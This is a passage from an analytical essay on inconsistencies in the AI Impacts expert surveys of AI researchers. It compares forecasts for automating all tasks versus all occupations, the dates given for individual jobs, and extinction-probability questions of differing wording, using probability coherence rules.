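# Inconsistencies between component and aggregate answers in surveys of AI researchers

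## What do the surveys ask, and which answers have to agree?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks AI researchers when machines will be able to do various kinds of human work, how good or bad the consequences will be, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends it to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the paper on the first round was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017.

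Several of the questions overlap, and some of the answers cannot all be true. Respondents expect machines to master all tasks decades before they master all occupations. One group's median probability for a narrower extinction question was also higher than another group's median for the broader question that includes it. To judge such conflicts, readers need to know what the survey asked, who answered which question, and which answers must logically agree.

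### The four rounds

The 2016 and 2022 rounds went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 the survey went to a random half of the previous year's authors, because a different survey used the other half. Of those invited, 738 (17%) replied.

The 2023 round was much larger. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The researchers found email addresses for 20,066 authors, and 18,459 of those addresses worked. They offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reports that the December 2024 round, whose results AI Impacts published only in September 2026, invited 19,874 addresses from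 the same six venues and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents in the analysis.

With response rates this low, the respondents may not represent their field. That matters much less for conflicts between answers, because the survey assigns its questions at random to people who have already started it. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts. In 2023, 1,714 people gave a date for the automation of all tasks, and a different 774 gave one for all occupations. Each respondent also saw four of 39 narrower tasks and one of three wordings of a question about extinction.

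Because questions are assigned at random, the groups' opinions should differ by no more than sampling error, even if the pool as a whole is biased. Selective skipping can't explain much of a difference either, since on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. So when two groups of several hundred people give very different answers, the cause is probably the questions themselves or how individual answers were combined into one figure.

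The questions have barely changed between rounds. AI Impacts has added some and edited a few outdated task descriptions. It also had test respondents think aloud as they answered, which should have caught the worst misreadings.

### All tasks and all occupations

Two of the survey's milestones describe machines that match or beat people in every area. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

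The other is full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and both end with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". If a company could build a machine in 2040 that operates on patients better and more cheaply than any surgeon, but hospitals, regulators and patients didn't accept it until 2070, the correct answer would be 2040. For the narrower tasks, the survey counts a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not the lab would choose to. Expected delays from customers, unions or licensing boards therefore shouldn't lead a respondent who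 has read the instructions to give a later date for either milestone.

In her first report on the 2022 round, Grace (2022) called FAOL "conceptually similar" to HLMI. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people also do every occupation better and more cheaply, so FAOL must arrive no later than HLMI. FAOL could arrive earlier, because machines could do every occupation and still fail at some task that isn't part of anyone's job. Grace and colleagues are a little more cautious, writing that achieving HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already happened or to suggest that it is close.

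### Two ways of asking for a date

The survey asks for dates in two formats, and each respondent gets the same one throughout. In the fixed-probabilities format the survey names a probability and the respondent supplies the time: in how many years will there be a 10% chance of the milestone, a 50% chance, a 90% chance? In the fixed-years format the survey names the time and the respondent supplies the probability: how likely is the milestone within 10 years, within 20, within 50? (For HLMI the last interval is 40 years. Somebody made a mistake in an early round, and the team has kept it so that the rounds stay comparable.)

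Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the raw answers from 2023. When asked for the years by which HLMI would reach fixed probabilities, the median respondent gave it a 10% chance in 5 years, a 50% chance in 20 years and a 90% chance in 50 years. When asked for the probabilities at fixed years, the median respondent gave it a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The 50% chance therefore comes 20 years later in the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues found later dates with fixed years in every round they compared, so a fair comparison between two milestones has to use the same format for both or mix the formats in the same proportion.

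Either way, a respondent supplies three points on a curve that shows the probability of the milestone rising over time. To produce a headline such as "50% by 2047", the team fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averages the curves' probabilities for each year. Newspapers print the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. That date comes from a pooled forecast, one computed from many people's answers, and may not match any one person's answer.

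### The rules of coherence

Whatever someone believes about AI, the probabilities they give to related events must follow the rules of probability to be coherent.

A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Every electrical fire is a fire. Somebody who gives a building a 6% chance of fire this year therefore cannot give it an 8% chance of an electrical fire. The reason is a simple addition:

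P(fire) = P(electrical fire) + P(fire of any other kind)

The last term can be zero but not negative. Two events are nested if one cannot happen without the other, as with these two. In the survey, extinction because humans fail to control AI is nested in extinction from AI advances of any kind.

The answers must also agree across deadlines. Anything that happens within 100 years happens at some time, so the chance of an event within 100 years cannot exceed its chance of ever happening. AI Impacts uses this rule to infer that a 5% chance of extinction within a century means at least a 5% chance for all time. The rule also applies to the three points that a respondent gives for each milestone. Someone who gives a 30% chance within 10 years cannot consistently give 20% within 20 years. Grace and colleagues discarded answers in which the probability fell over time, calling them "logically impossible".

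If a milestone requires several capabilities, it cannot be reached before the last of them. For example, if a respondent gives a 50% chance that machines can do a truck driver's job by 2035 and a 50% chance that they can do a surgeon's by 2060, the respondent's 50% date for both jobs cannot be earlier than 2060, because doing both requires doing the surgeon's. That date can be much later, depending on how the capabilities are related. If ten occupations each have a 50% chance by 2060 and are independent of one another, the chance that machines can do all ten by then is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If a single breakthrough would make all ten possible together, the chance is 50%.

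Early dates for a few of the parts are therefore compatible with a very late date for the whole. A respondent's answers imply an early date for the whole only if they give every part a high probability of being automated early. If two jobs each have a 90% chance of being automated by a given date, the chance that at least one is not is at most 20%, so the chance that both are must be at least 80%. With hundreds of occupations at 90% each, that minimum falls to zero.

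Finally, if the routes to an event are mutually exclusive and cover every case, their probabilities must add up to the probability of the event. For example, probabilities of 3% for an electrical fire, 2% for a kitchen fire and 1% for all other fires add up to 6% for a fire of any kind. If the routes overlap, adding their probabilities counts some futures twice and gives too high a total. The survey requires answers to add up in one question, about the long-run effect of HLMI, where respondents have to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

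If an event requires several steps, its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20% give 4%. The question about long-run effects covers one such step, because respondents are told to assume that HLMI will exist. Someone who answers 5% for "extremely bad" and thinks there is an 80% chance that HLMI ever arrives is therefore committed to a 4% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI.

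All of these rules assume that the questions use words in the same sense and rest on the same assumptions. But the HLMI question includes the assumption that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question does not. A respondent who takes the risk of war or collapse seriously could give FAOL a later date than HLMI for that reason alone.

### Coherent is not the same as accurate

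Coherence is a weak requirement, because very different forecasts can meet it. One respondent may give HLMI a 1% chance by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100, while another gives 90% and 99%. Both respondents are coherent, but they can hardly both be good forecasters, and the coherence rules give no reason to prefer either one.

Incoherence is more informative, because it guarantees some error that the person could have avoided. Go back to the 6% for fire and the 8% for an electrical fire. A common way to score forecasts is to count a thing that happens as 1 and a thing that does not as 0, take the distance between each forecast and the result, and square it; lower scores are better. Now replace both numbers with 7%:

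| What happens | Score with 6% and 8% | Score with 7% and 7% |
|---|---|---|
| No fire | 0.0100 | 0.0098 |
| Electrical fire | 1.7300 | 1.7298 |
| Some other fire | 0.8900 | 0.8698 |

The corrected pair does better in every case, even though the correction required no new information about the building. The exercise doesn't show which of the two original numbers was the bad one. Perhaps 6% was a careful estimate and 8% a slip, or the other way round.

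AI Impacts lists inconsistent predictions first among the survey's limitations. Grace and colleagues warn that if seemingly unimportant differences in wording change the answers a lot, even the pooled answer to any single question is probably not an accurate guide. They also point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

### One person's answers and two groups' answers

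The rules of coherence bind the beliefs of one person. It matters a lot, then, whether two conflicting answers came from the same respondent.

Some respondents answer questions about both individual occupations and the full automation of labor (FAOL). They first estimate when four occupations will be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then think of an occupation they expect to be among the last automated, and estimate when that will happen. Finally, they estimate when FAOL will happen. A respondent who sees an even chance that surgeons' work will be automated within 40 years, and an even chance that all occupations will be automated within 30, has given inconsistent answers, because "all occupations" includes surgeons. The survey's data can directly reveal such inconsistencies within one person's answers.

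The comparison between HLMI and FAOL is different because, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants got one question and others got the other. Nobody answered both, so nobody contradicted themselves. Any conflict between the two sets of answers is a between-respondent inconsistency, as is any conflict between answers to the three wordings of the extinction question.

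Because the groups were assigned at random, each would probably have answered much as the other did if they had swapped questions. Such a conflict is therefore fairly strong evidence that the same population gives incompatible answers depending on which question it is asked. But a particular researcher who saw the questions side by side might not give both answers. Some would presumably notice the conflict and change a number, and others might explain that they had understood "task" and "occupation" in ways that remove it. AI Impacts deliberately separates the wordings to find out how much answers depend on phrasing, so no respondent has to reconcile them.

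## Why are all tasks expected decades before all occupations?

In every round of the survey, respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forecast a date more than fifty years earlier than the date another group forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL). The table shows the year in which each pooled forecast reaches 50% probability. The last column shows the number of years until FAOL divided by the number of years until HLMI, both counted from the year of the survey.

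| Round | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (HLMI 1,714; FAOL 774) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The respondent totals for each round come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but only some of those respondents were asked either question. For FAOL in the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues give 2136 in their text, while a prediction-market page, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance ...*, gives 2138 and refers to an appendix of the preprint. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio.hu.

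The gap between the two forecasts has shrunk from 104 years to 56 because both waits have become shorter, but FAOL is still about four times as far away as HLMI. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved more than 25 years later. It's hard to see how the same six years of news could have had opposite effects if both groups were forecasting the same event, though some of the difference is probably noise, because the 2022 round was small. The FAOL answers do respond to events, since both dates moved earlier from 2022 to 2023, the year of ChatGPT, and Grace and colleagues found both changes statistically significant among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format.

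The gap is much smaller at low probabilities. The pooled 2023 forecasts reach 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, ten years apart. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the same answers, the 20% dates are 2031 and 2051, and the 50% dates are 2047 and 2110. From 10% to 50%, the wait for FAOL is three and a half to four times the wait for HLMI. Respondents seem to have lengthened the whole timescale by a roughly constant factor when they thought about occupations. If they had all added the same fixed delay, the two curves would be equally far apart at every probability.

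Some of the gap at 50% comes from the fitted curves. Half of the respondents answered in the fixed-years format, which usually stops at 50 years, so for them a date 93 years away is an extrapolation. But both 20% dates fall well within the range the survey covered, and they're still 20 years apart. The unfitted answers from 2016 are also late. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports that round, the median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance in 50 years, 50% in 100 years and 90% in 200 years. In the same round, the pooled forecast put HLMI 45 years away.

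### Two names for nearly the same event

Katja Grace meant "task" broadly enough that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task. The FAOL definition uses the word this way, where "carry out the task" refers to the work of a whole occupation. On this reading, HLMI should come only slightly later than FAOL.

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts" between tasks and occupations. If the two questions describe the same event, they say, the gap looks like a framing effect, in which the way of asking changes the answer. But respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the team does, or other differences between the questions may matter. According to Portfolio.hu, the cause was still unclear after the 2024 round, although the team thought that the definitions and the way of asking might be part of it.

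Repeating the survey hasn't explained the gap, because almost all of the questions stayed the same, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes for the second round. Repeating the questions helps track opinion over time and shows that the gap isn't a fluke of one sample. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote that the two questions had "as always" received very different answers. But when two questions differ in several ways, asking both again can't show which difference matters.

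A little arithmetic does narrow the field. Suppose that a share *s* of the FAOL group misread the question and gave FAOL no chance at all by 2047, and that everybody else answered as the HLMI group did, with an average of 50%. The pooled probability of FAOL by 2047 would then be

(1 − *s*) × 50%

In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the FAOL forecast doesn't reach 20% until 2051, so it must be below 20% in 2047. The formula gives less than 20% only if *s* is more than 60%. That is a minimum, because most people who misread the question would still have given FAOL some chance by 2047. The share could be smaller if the people who misread it were mostly those who would otherwise have given early dates, but there's no obvious reason why they would be. Whatever explains the gap therefore has to apply to most respondents.

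### Did the FAOL group expect a catastrophe?

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science will not suffer a major disruption, so the two groups could have agreed completely about the technology and still given different dates.

But disruption can explain the gap only if respondents consider it more likely than not. If science continues undisrupted, machines have a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047, and therefore at least a 50% chance of doing every occupation. If the chance of FAOL by then is below 20% once disruption is allowed for, the chance of reaching 2047 without a disruption is at most 40% (20/50). The average respondent would have to see at least a 60% chance that something disrupts science within 24 years. By 2037, the forecast is above 20% for HLMI and about 10% for FAOL, which requires at least a 50% chance of disruption within 14 years.

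It is unclear whether AI researchers consider such a disruption likely enough to explain the gap. Their median probability for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 5% in the 2023 round. Disruption is a much wider category, and someone could reasonably give it several times that probability. But it would have to set AI back by decades, which the COVID-19 pandemic did not do. The gap was also about as large in 2016, well before any prominent campaign to pause AI development.

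People in the FAOL group never saw the sentence about disruption, so they would have had to think of catastrophe by themselves while answering a question about jobs. Some probably did, and the missing sentence may account for a few years of the gap. AI Impacts could easily test this by adding the sentence to the FAOL question for a random half of the respondents who get that question.

### Thinking about surgeons first

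Respondents reach the FAOL question only after dating the four named occupations and one that they expect to be among the last automated. A consistent respondent can't then date FAOL earlier than that last occupation. The HLMI group's answers have no comparable lower limit. Its members have to imagine "every task" unaided, and many may picture the sort of task that AI researchers usually work on instead of searching for the hardest one.

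If that's the cause, the FAOL answers may be the more careful ones. The sequence makes people look for the bottleneck, which determines when everything is automated, while the HLMI group may have forgotten about the difficult cases. People tend to assume that the later date is the mistake, perhaps because 2116 sounds absurdly remote to anybody who follows AI closely.

If this explanation is right, respondents would give a much earlier date for FAOL if AI Impacts asked about it without the preceding questions, and a later date for HLMI if they first had to name the last task that machines will master. The existing data allow a weaker check. Each respondent saw four tasks drawn at random from a list that ranges from folding laundry to solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. If examples shape people's idea of "everything", respondents who saw hard tasks before the HLMI question should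 have given later dates for HLMI than those who saw easy ones. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so anyone can run this comparison.

Question order alone would need an unusually strong effect to explain why the expected wait for FAOL is nearly four times as long as the wait for HLMI. The survey's one framing effect of known size doubled the wait. In 2023, the pooled wait for HLMI was 34 years in the fixed-years format and 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format. Two independent effects of that size would be enough to explain the gap.

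### Feasible or adopted?

Perhaps respondents remembered to ignore adoption when they dated HLMI but forgot when they dated FAOL. "Machine intelligence" suggests a laboratory, while "full automation of labor" suggests a world in which nobody has a job, which would require investment, new laws and overcoming opposition from trade unions. Grace and colleagues listed this misreading as a possibility in the preprint of their paper on the 2023 round, based on their experience of testing the questions.

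At least one review of forecasting methods has interpreted FAOL this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which the definition rules out. If people who study forecasts professionally can misread the definition, so can a respondent hurrying through a 15-minute questionnaire. This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because a reviewer, unlike the respondents, knows about the gap and has a motive to find a definition that explains it.

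The shape of the forecasts also counts against a simple version of this idea. If every respondent had added 60 years for adoption, the 10% date for FAOL would be 60 years after the 10% date for HLMI, but it is only ten years after. Adoption could still produce the observed curves if respondents disagreed about how long it takes, with some adding a few years and others a century. This is quite plausible, since people who expect HLMI soon may also expect companies to adopt it quickly, which would keep the early part of the FAOL curve close to the HLMI curve.

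Half a century is nevertheless a long time for employers to keep paying people for work that machines do better and more cheaply. In online discussions of the gap, some readers have argued that competition would keep the delay short. If a company automates everything except its chief executive, the chief executive becomes the bottleneck, and a rival that automates that job too can take its customers. This argument is strongest for private companies in open markets and much weaker for hospitals, courts and schools, where regulators can keep machines out for as long as voters want. Since FAOL requires *all* occupations, respondents who were thinking of adoption could expect a handful of protected professions to delay it indefinitely.

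Legal responsibility works in a similar way. Somebody has to be liable when an operation goes wrong, and a respondent may feel that a machine can't do a surgeon's job until it can carry that liability. The definitions tell people to ignore things like jury service, but it isn't clear whether liability is one of them. A respondent who doesn't ignore liability, and who names "judge" as one of the last occupations to be automated, may believe that it never will be. If respondents had judges and priests in mind, that would suggest legal or human barriers, while plumbers would suggest a different reason.

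Discomfort about losing control, another explanation suggested in the online debate, does not seem to explain why respondents expect FAOL so much later than HLMI. The suggestion is that they put FAOL in the distant future because they don't want to contemplate machines doing every job, including those of ministers, generals and central bankers, which would mean humans were no longer in charge. But "every task" also includes governing and commanding, so the same discomfort should have delayed the HLMI date at least as much.

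### Hands

The preprint also mentions that people may misread the questions by thinking of occupations as including physical work and tasks as purely mental. Loading a truck or operating on a patient requires physical work, but "machine intelligence" may make people think of a program running on a server. The gap would then reflect the extra time they expect robotics to need.

The dates for individual tasks give little support to the idea that researchers saw physical skill as the great obstacle. If they had, they should have given the physical tasks late dates, but in 2023 they expected machines to have an even chance of folding laundry within about a decade. Four of the 39 tasks need a longer scale on Grace and colleagues' chart, and only one of these, installing the wiring in a house, is physical. The other three are writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving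 a Millennium Prize problem. Researchers also gave a later date for automating their own job, which they do mostly at a keyboard, than for any of the 39 tasks.

The robotics explanation also requires respondents to hold an odd view. They would have to think that machines better than people at every mental task, including designing robots, planning experiments and running factories, would need another half-century or more to build capable robotic hands. Yet when the survey asked them to suppose that HLMI existed, their median answer was an 80% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within 30 years. Physical work may well add some years to the FAOL date, but it's hard to see how it could add 69.

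### Is a job more than its tasks?

Respondents may also have rejected the idea that an occupation is a bundle of tasks. In machine learning, a task is usually narrow and has a clear measure of success, such as transcribing a recording or answering a set of exam questions. Much of people's work is not defined this clearly. A shop manager, for example, has to notice that a new employee is unhappy, decide which problem to deal with first, and answer for the year's results. A machine could therefore outperform people at every clearly defined task and still be bad at running a shop.

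This reading only requires respondents to use "task" in its ordinary professional sense, whereas the adoption explanation requires them to ignore an instruction. Most AI researchers might well use the word that way, so this reading could meet the requirement that the cause affect more than 60% of the group.

The task dates fit this reading better than the robotics explanation. The three late mental tasks are long and open-ended, and part of the work is deciding what to try. The tasks respondents expect soon are mostly well specified, such as transcribing speech or writing simple code from examples. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they started in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from those estimates and got a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for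 FAOL. That would make sense if researchers think about tasks as they do about progress in their own area, where they can compare benchmark results from year to year, but think about occupations differently. The extrapolation can't confirm this explanation, though, because human level in a single research area is an easier target than either milestone.

Answers to another survey question give a rough idea of how long a real delay between the two milestones might be. Respondents assumed HLMI would be achieved and estimated how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans in all professions two years and 30 years after that. The median answers were 10% and 60%. FAOL only requires machines to be better, not vastly better, so the typical respondent to this question thinks it more likely than not that FAOL follows HLMI within 30 years.

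That is less than half of the 69 years in the 2023 forecasts. The comparison isn't exact, because pooled dates can be further apart than the typical delay if respondents also see a good chance that the last step takes centuries or never happens. Still, the answers suggest that most respondents don't think HLMI means machines have overtaken people in every profession by a wide margin, so "task" and "occupation" may really differ in meaning. They also suggest that, when asked to assume HLMI exists, respondents expect the professions to follow much sooner than the separate FAOL question would indicate.

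Most plausibly, then, respondents took "task" more narrowly than Grace intended, and the sequence of questions about jobs drew the FAOL group's attention to the hardest occupations. Some respondents probably also gave later dates because they were thinking about adoption. How much each cause contributed is a guess, since no published comparison isolates any of them. AI Impacts could separate them by giving random groups versions of the FAOL question that each differ in one respect: one without the preceding questions about jobs, one limited to work done at a computer, and one that says explicitly that a whole occupation counts as a task. If the last version moved the date from 2098 to somewhere near 2042, most of the gap would be due to how respondents interpreted "task".

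## Are single jobs and tasks dated later than the whole they belong to?

In 2023, researchers' pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. They gave later dates for automating the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher, even though HLMI covers all tasks. They also gave a later date for one of the 39 narrower tasks, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. They dated no single job or task later than full automation of labor (FAOL).

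Full automation of labor (FAOL) requires every job to be automatable, so it is consistent to date a single job earlier than FAOL. But if jobs consist of tasks, dating a job later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is inconsistent, because HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task.

The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the expected waits for the six tasks that respondents thought were more than ten years away, but not for the four jobs. Their journal article charts all the milestones from earliest to latest, so readers can roughly estimate each job's date from the milestones next to it.

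| Milestone in the 2023 survey | Years until 50% | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver (job) | about 12 | about 2035 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 22 | 2045 |
| **HLMI (every task)** | 24 | 2047 |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 27 | 2050 |
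| Surgeon (job) | at least 27 | 2050 or later |
| AI researcher (job) | longer than surgeon | after surgeon |
| **FAOL (every job)** | 93 | 2116 |

Retail salesperson, the fourth job, comes before truck driver.

### Tasks close to the limit

The mathematics problem is the weakest of the three examples, although it looks like the clearest violation because it is literally a task. Respondents estimated when a machine given a list of problems such as the Millennium Prize problems could solve one without further human input. HLMI requires machines to do each task better and more cheaply than human workers, and in 2023 human workers hadn't solved these problems either. A machine could therefore be a better and cheaper mathematician than any person and still need several years to solve one.

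Three years is also a small difference for a question that only about 250 people answered. Grace and colleagues tested whether the date for publishable theorems had changed between 2022 and 2023, using the half of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, and found a margin of error of about seven years either way.

The tasks dated just before HLMI satisfy the rule, but only narrowly. If theorem proving has a 50% chance by 2045, its chance by 2047 is probably only slightly higher, say 53%. HLMI includes theorem proving and has a 50% chance by 2047. So if machines can prove publishable theorems by then, the chance that they can also do everything else must be 50/53, or about 94%. Respondents would have to see theorem proving as very nearly the last thing machines will master, which is hard to reconcile with a date of 2050 or later for surgery.

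The HLMI date was not always so close to the task dates. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and the date for theorem proving hardly moved. These revisions could be consistent if respondents had changed their minds about harder tasks that weren't on the list. But the HLMI shift seems more likely to reflect optimism about "machine intelligence" that respondents picked up from others after ChatGPT than a review of separate tasks, though the published figures aren't enough to tell.

 

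Put more plainly, people may have become more optimistic about machine intelligence in general without going back over what it would have to do.

### Surgeons

The date for surgeons conflicts more seriously with the date for HLMI. Operating, diagnosing and checking on patients are all tasks, and the definitions of HLMI and of an automatable occupation make the same exceptions for adoption and for advantages of being human. However, the respondents who dated jobs did not date HLMI.

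Question order can't explain this conflict, though it might explain the late date for FAOL. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, respondents date all four jobs, including surgeon, in one grid before they have to think of a job that will be among the last to become automatable. That makes it more likely that the word "occupation" itself leads people to give later dates, perhaps because it suggests a person with responsibilities instead of a list of procedures.

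The conflict may also be fairly new. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average 50% answer, excluding extreme answers, fell by about six years for surgeons and about 12 years for HLMI between 2022 and 2023. If surgeons were already dated later than HLMI in 2022, the gap was smaller than in 2023.

The 2016 results don't show a clear conflict for surgeons either. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the median answers for each job in both formats, and AI Impacts also gives them for the job that each respondent expected to be among the last:

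| Job, 2016 survey | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| One of the last jobs | 50, 100, 200 | 0%, 0%, 3.5% |

Forecasts for surgeons reached a 50% chance after 30 years in one question format and 50 years in the other. When answers from both formats were combined, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached a 50% chance after 45 years.

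### AI researchers on their own job

The 2016 survey already showed this conflict for the job of AI researcher. Even in the question format that produces earlier dates, the median respondent gave an even chance of the job being automated within 50 years, five years later than the pooled date for HLMI. In the other format, the median chance of automation within 50 years was only 10%.

One random half of the respondents gave their own job a 50% chance of being automated within 50 years, and the other half gave it a 10% chance. For truck drivers, the two question formats agreed exactly at ten years. The format therefore mattered more for the job respondents knew best, though one would expect their answers about it to be steadier. This is probably in large part because the date is further away, since the formats also disagree widely about surgeons.

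The AI researcher question was also the one people skipped most often in 2023. In the fixed-probabilities format, 90.3% of those who saw it answered, compared with an average of 96% across the survey. Some may have found the question too hard, and others may have stopped before the last row of the grid. The missing answers can't have distorted the forecast much, because even if everyone who skipped the question believed that machines could already do the job, including them would raise the pooled probability for that format by less than ten percentage points in any year.

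A respondent can coherently expect machines to write a machine-learning paper years before they can replace an AI researcher. In the survey's task, a person supplies the research question, and the paper only has to be good enough for a leading conference. A researcher also has to choose questions, abandon bad ones and supervise other people, and a machine counts as able to do the job only if it does it better and more cheaply than a human. But HLMI also covers all of that if choosing a research question counts as a task. A respondent who thinks it doesn't can consistently expect HLMI before machines can replace AI researchers.

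Researchers may date their own job late because they know how much of it falls outside any benchmark, or because they overrate how special it is. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because it included no surgeons or shop assistants for comparison. It does show that researchers were willing to change their minds. Between 2022 and 2023, the average 50% answer for AI researchers fell by about 22 years in the fixed-probabilities format, by far the largest change among the four jobs, while the answer for truck drivers stayed the same. AI researcher is also the only one of the four jobs with an earlier date in 2023 than in 2016.

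### The last job to go

Respondents name an occupation likely to be "among the final ones" to become automatable, and they date it just before they date FAOL. Comparing the two dates checks whether each person's answers are consistent. FAOL can't come before that job becomes automatable, but it can come later, because some other job might be harder to automate.

The 2016 medians fail this check slightly. According to AI Impacts, the median time until a 50% chance was 100 years for the late job and 90 for FAOL. If the same people had answered both questions and each had dated FAOL no earlier than their chosen job, the median for FAOL could not have been lower than the median for the job. So at least one person must have given contradictory answers or skipped one of the questions.

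The conflict may depend on only one or two people's answers. Only 97 respondents dated FAOL in 2016, about half of them in this format, and most probably chose round numbers. With an even number of answers, the median is the average of the middle two, so a median of 90 could mean that one person wrote 80 and the next wrote 100. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on that round, gives the FAOL median as 100 years instead of 90, and with that figure the conflict disappears.

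A proper test would compare each person's two dates and count how often FAOL came first. Grace and colleagues report no such count for 2022 or 2023, although the anonymised answers are public. They do report that, in the fixed-probabilities format, the average date for the late job moved about 32 years earlier between those rounds and the date for FAOL moved about 38. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they are what one would expect if people based their FAOL date on the job they had just named.

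Grace and colleagues also sorted the jobs that people named in 2023 into the categories of O*NET, a US database of occupations. The most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sport and media (39). Neither law nor the building trades were in the top five. So judges, whom society may refuse to replace, and plumbers, who need skilled hands, don't seem to be the main reason respondents put FAOL so late. Many named work close to their own, perhaps partly because "AI researcher" was the last job they had dated.

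The 2016 median dates for automation put AI research near the end, but still 50 years before the last jobs. That gap seems long, because once machines do AI research better and more cheaply than people, they can work on automating whatever is left. The median respondent in the same round gave about even odds to the argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. These views don't strictly contradict each other, because the speed-up may not happen, but anyone who takes it seriously should expect a much shorter gap.

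### Extrapolating from progress so far

Besides the direct questions about HLMI (24 years away in 2023) and FAOL (93 years), there is a third route to a date: the 19-year extrapolation from respondents' estimates of progress towards human level in their own areas. Grace and colleagues assume that each area keeps progressing at the same rate:

projected years = years in the area ÷ fraction of the distance covered

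Someone who has worked in an area for five years and thinks it has come a quarter of the way gets a projection of 20 years.

As printed, the formula gives the time from when the respondent started working in the area, so the person in the example would have only 15 years left to wait. Grace and colleagues compare the 19 years directly with waits that start in 2023 and don't mention subtracting the years already worked. If they didn't subtract them, the remaining wait would be about 14 years, because the median respondent had worked in their area for five. Assuming a constant rate probably also makes the projection too long, because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and 17% said it had been slower.

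The result is a forecast for a typical area, whereas HLMI requires machines to master every task, so it supports the HLMI date over the FAOL date less than it seems to. Half of the projections are longer than 19 years. If all of these areas had to reach human level first, HLMI could not arrive until the slowest of them did, which could take far longer than 24 years.

However, HLMI does not require success in every area. It would need abilities such as speech recognition, but methods such as reinforcement learning might turn out to be unnecessary, so Grace and colleagues say that no particular share of areas corresponds to human-level performance overall. The projection is therefore compatible with either date, and the closeness of 19 and 24 is weak evidence that the HLMI answers are right.

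## Did researchers give a narrower extinction question a higher probability?

In 2023, one group of AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Another group, which AI Impacts asked only about such a catastrophe resulting from humans' inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. Different understandings of "task" and "job" partly explain the conflicts over dates. Differences in interpretation are a much weaker explanation here, because the two questions were nearly identical except that one named a cause. But the difference between 5% and 10% depends on very few answers.

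### The wording

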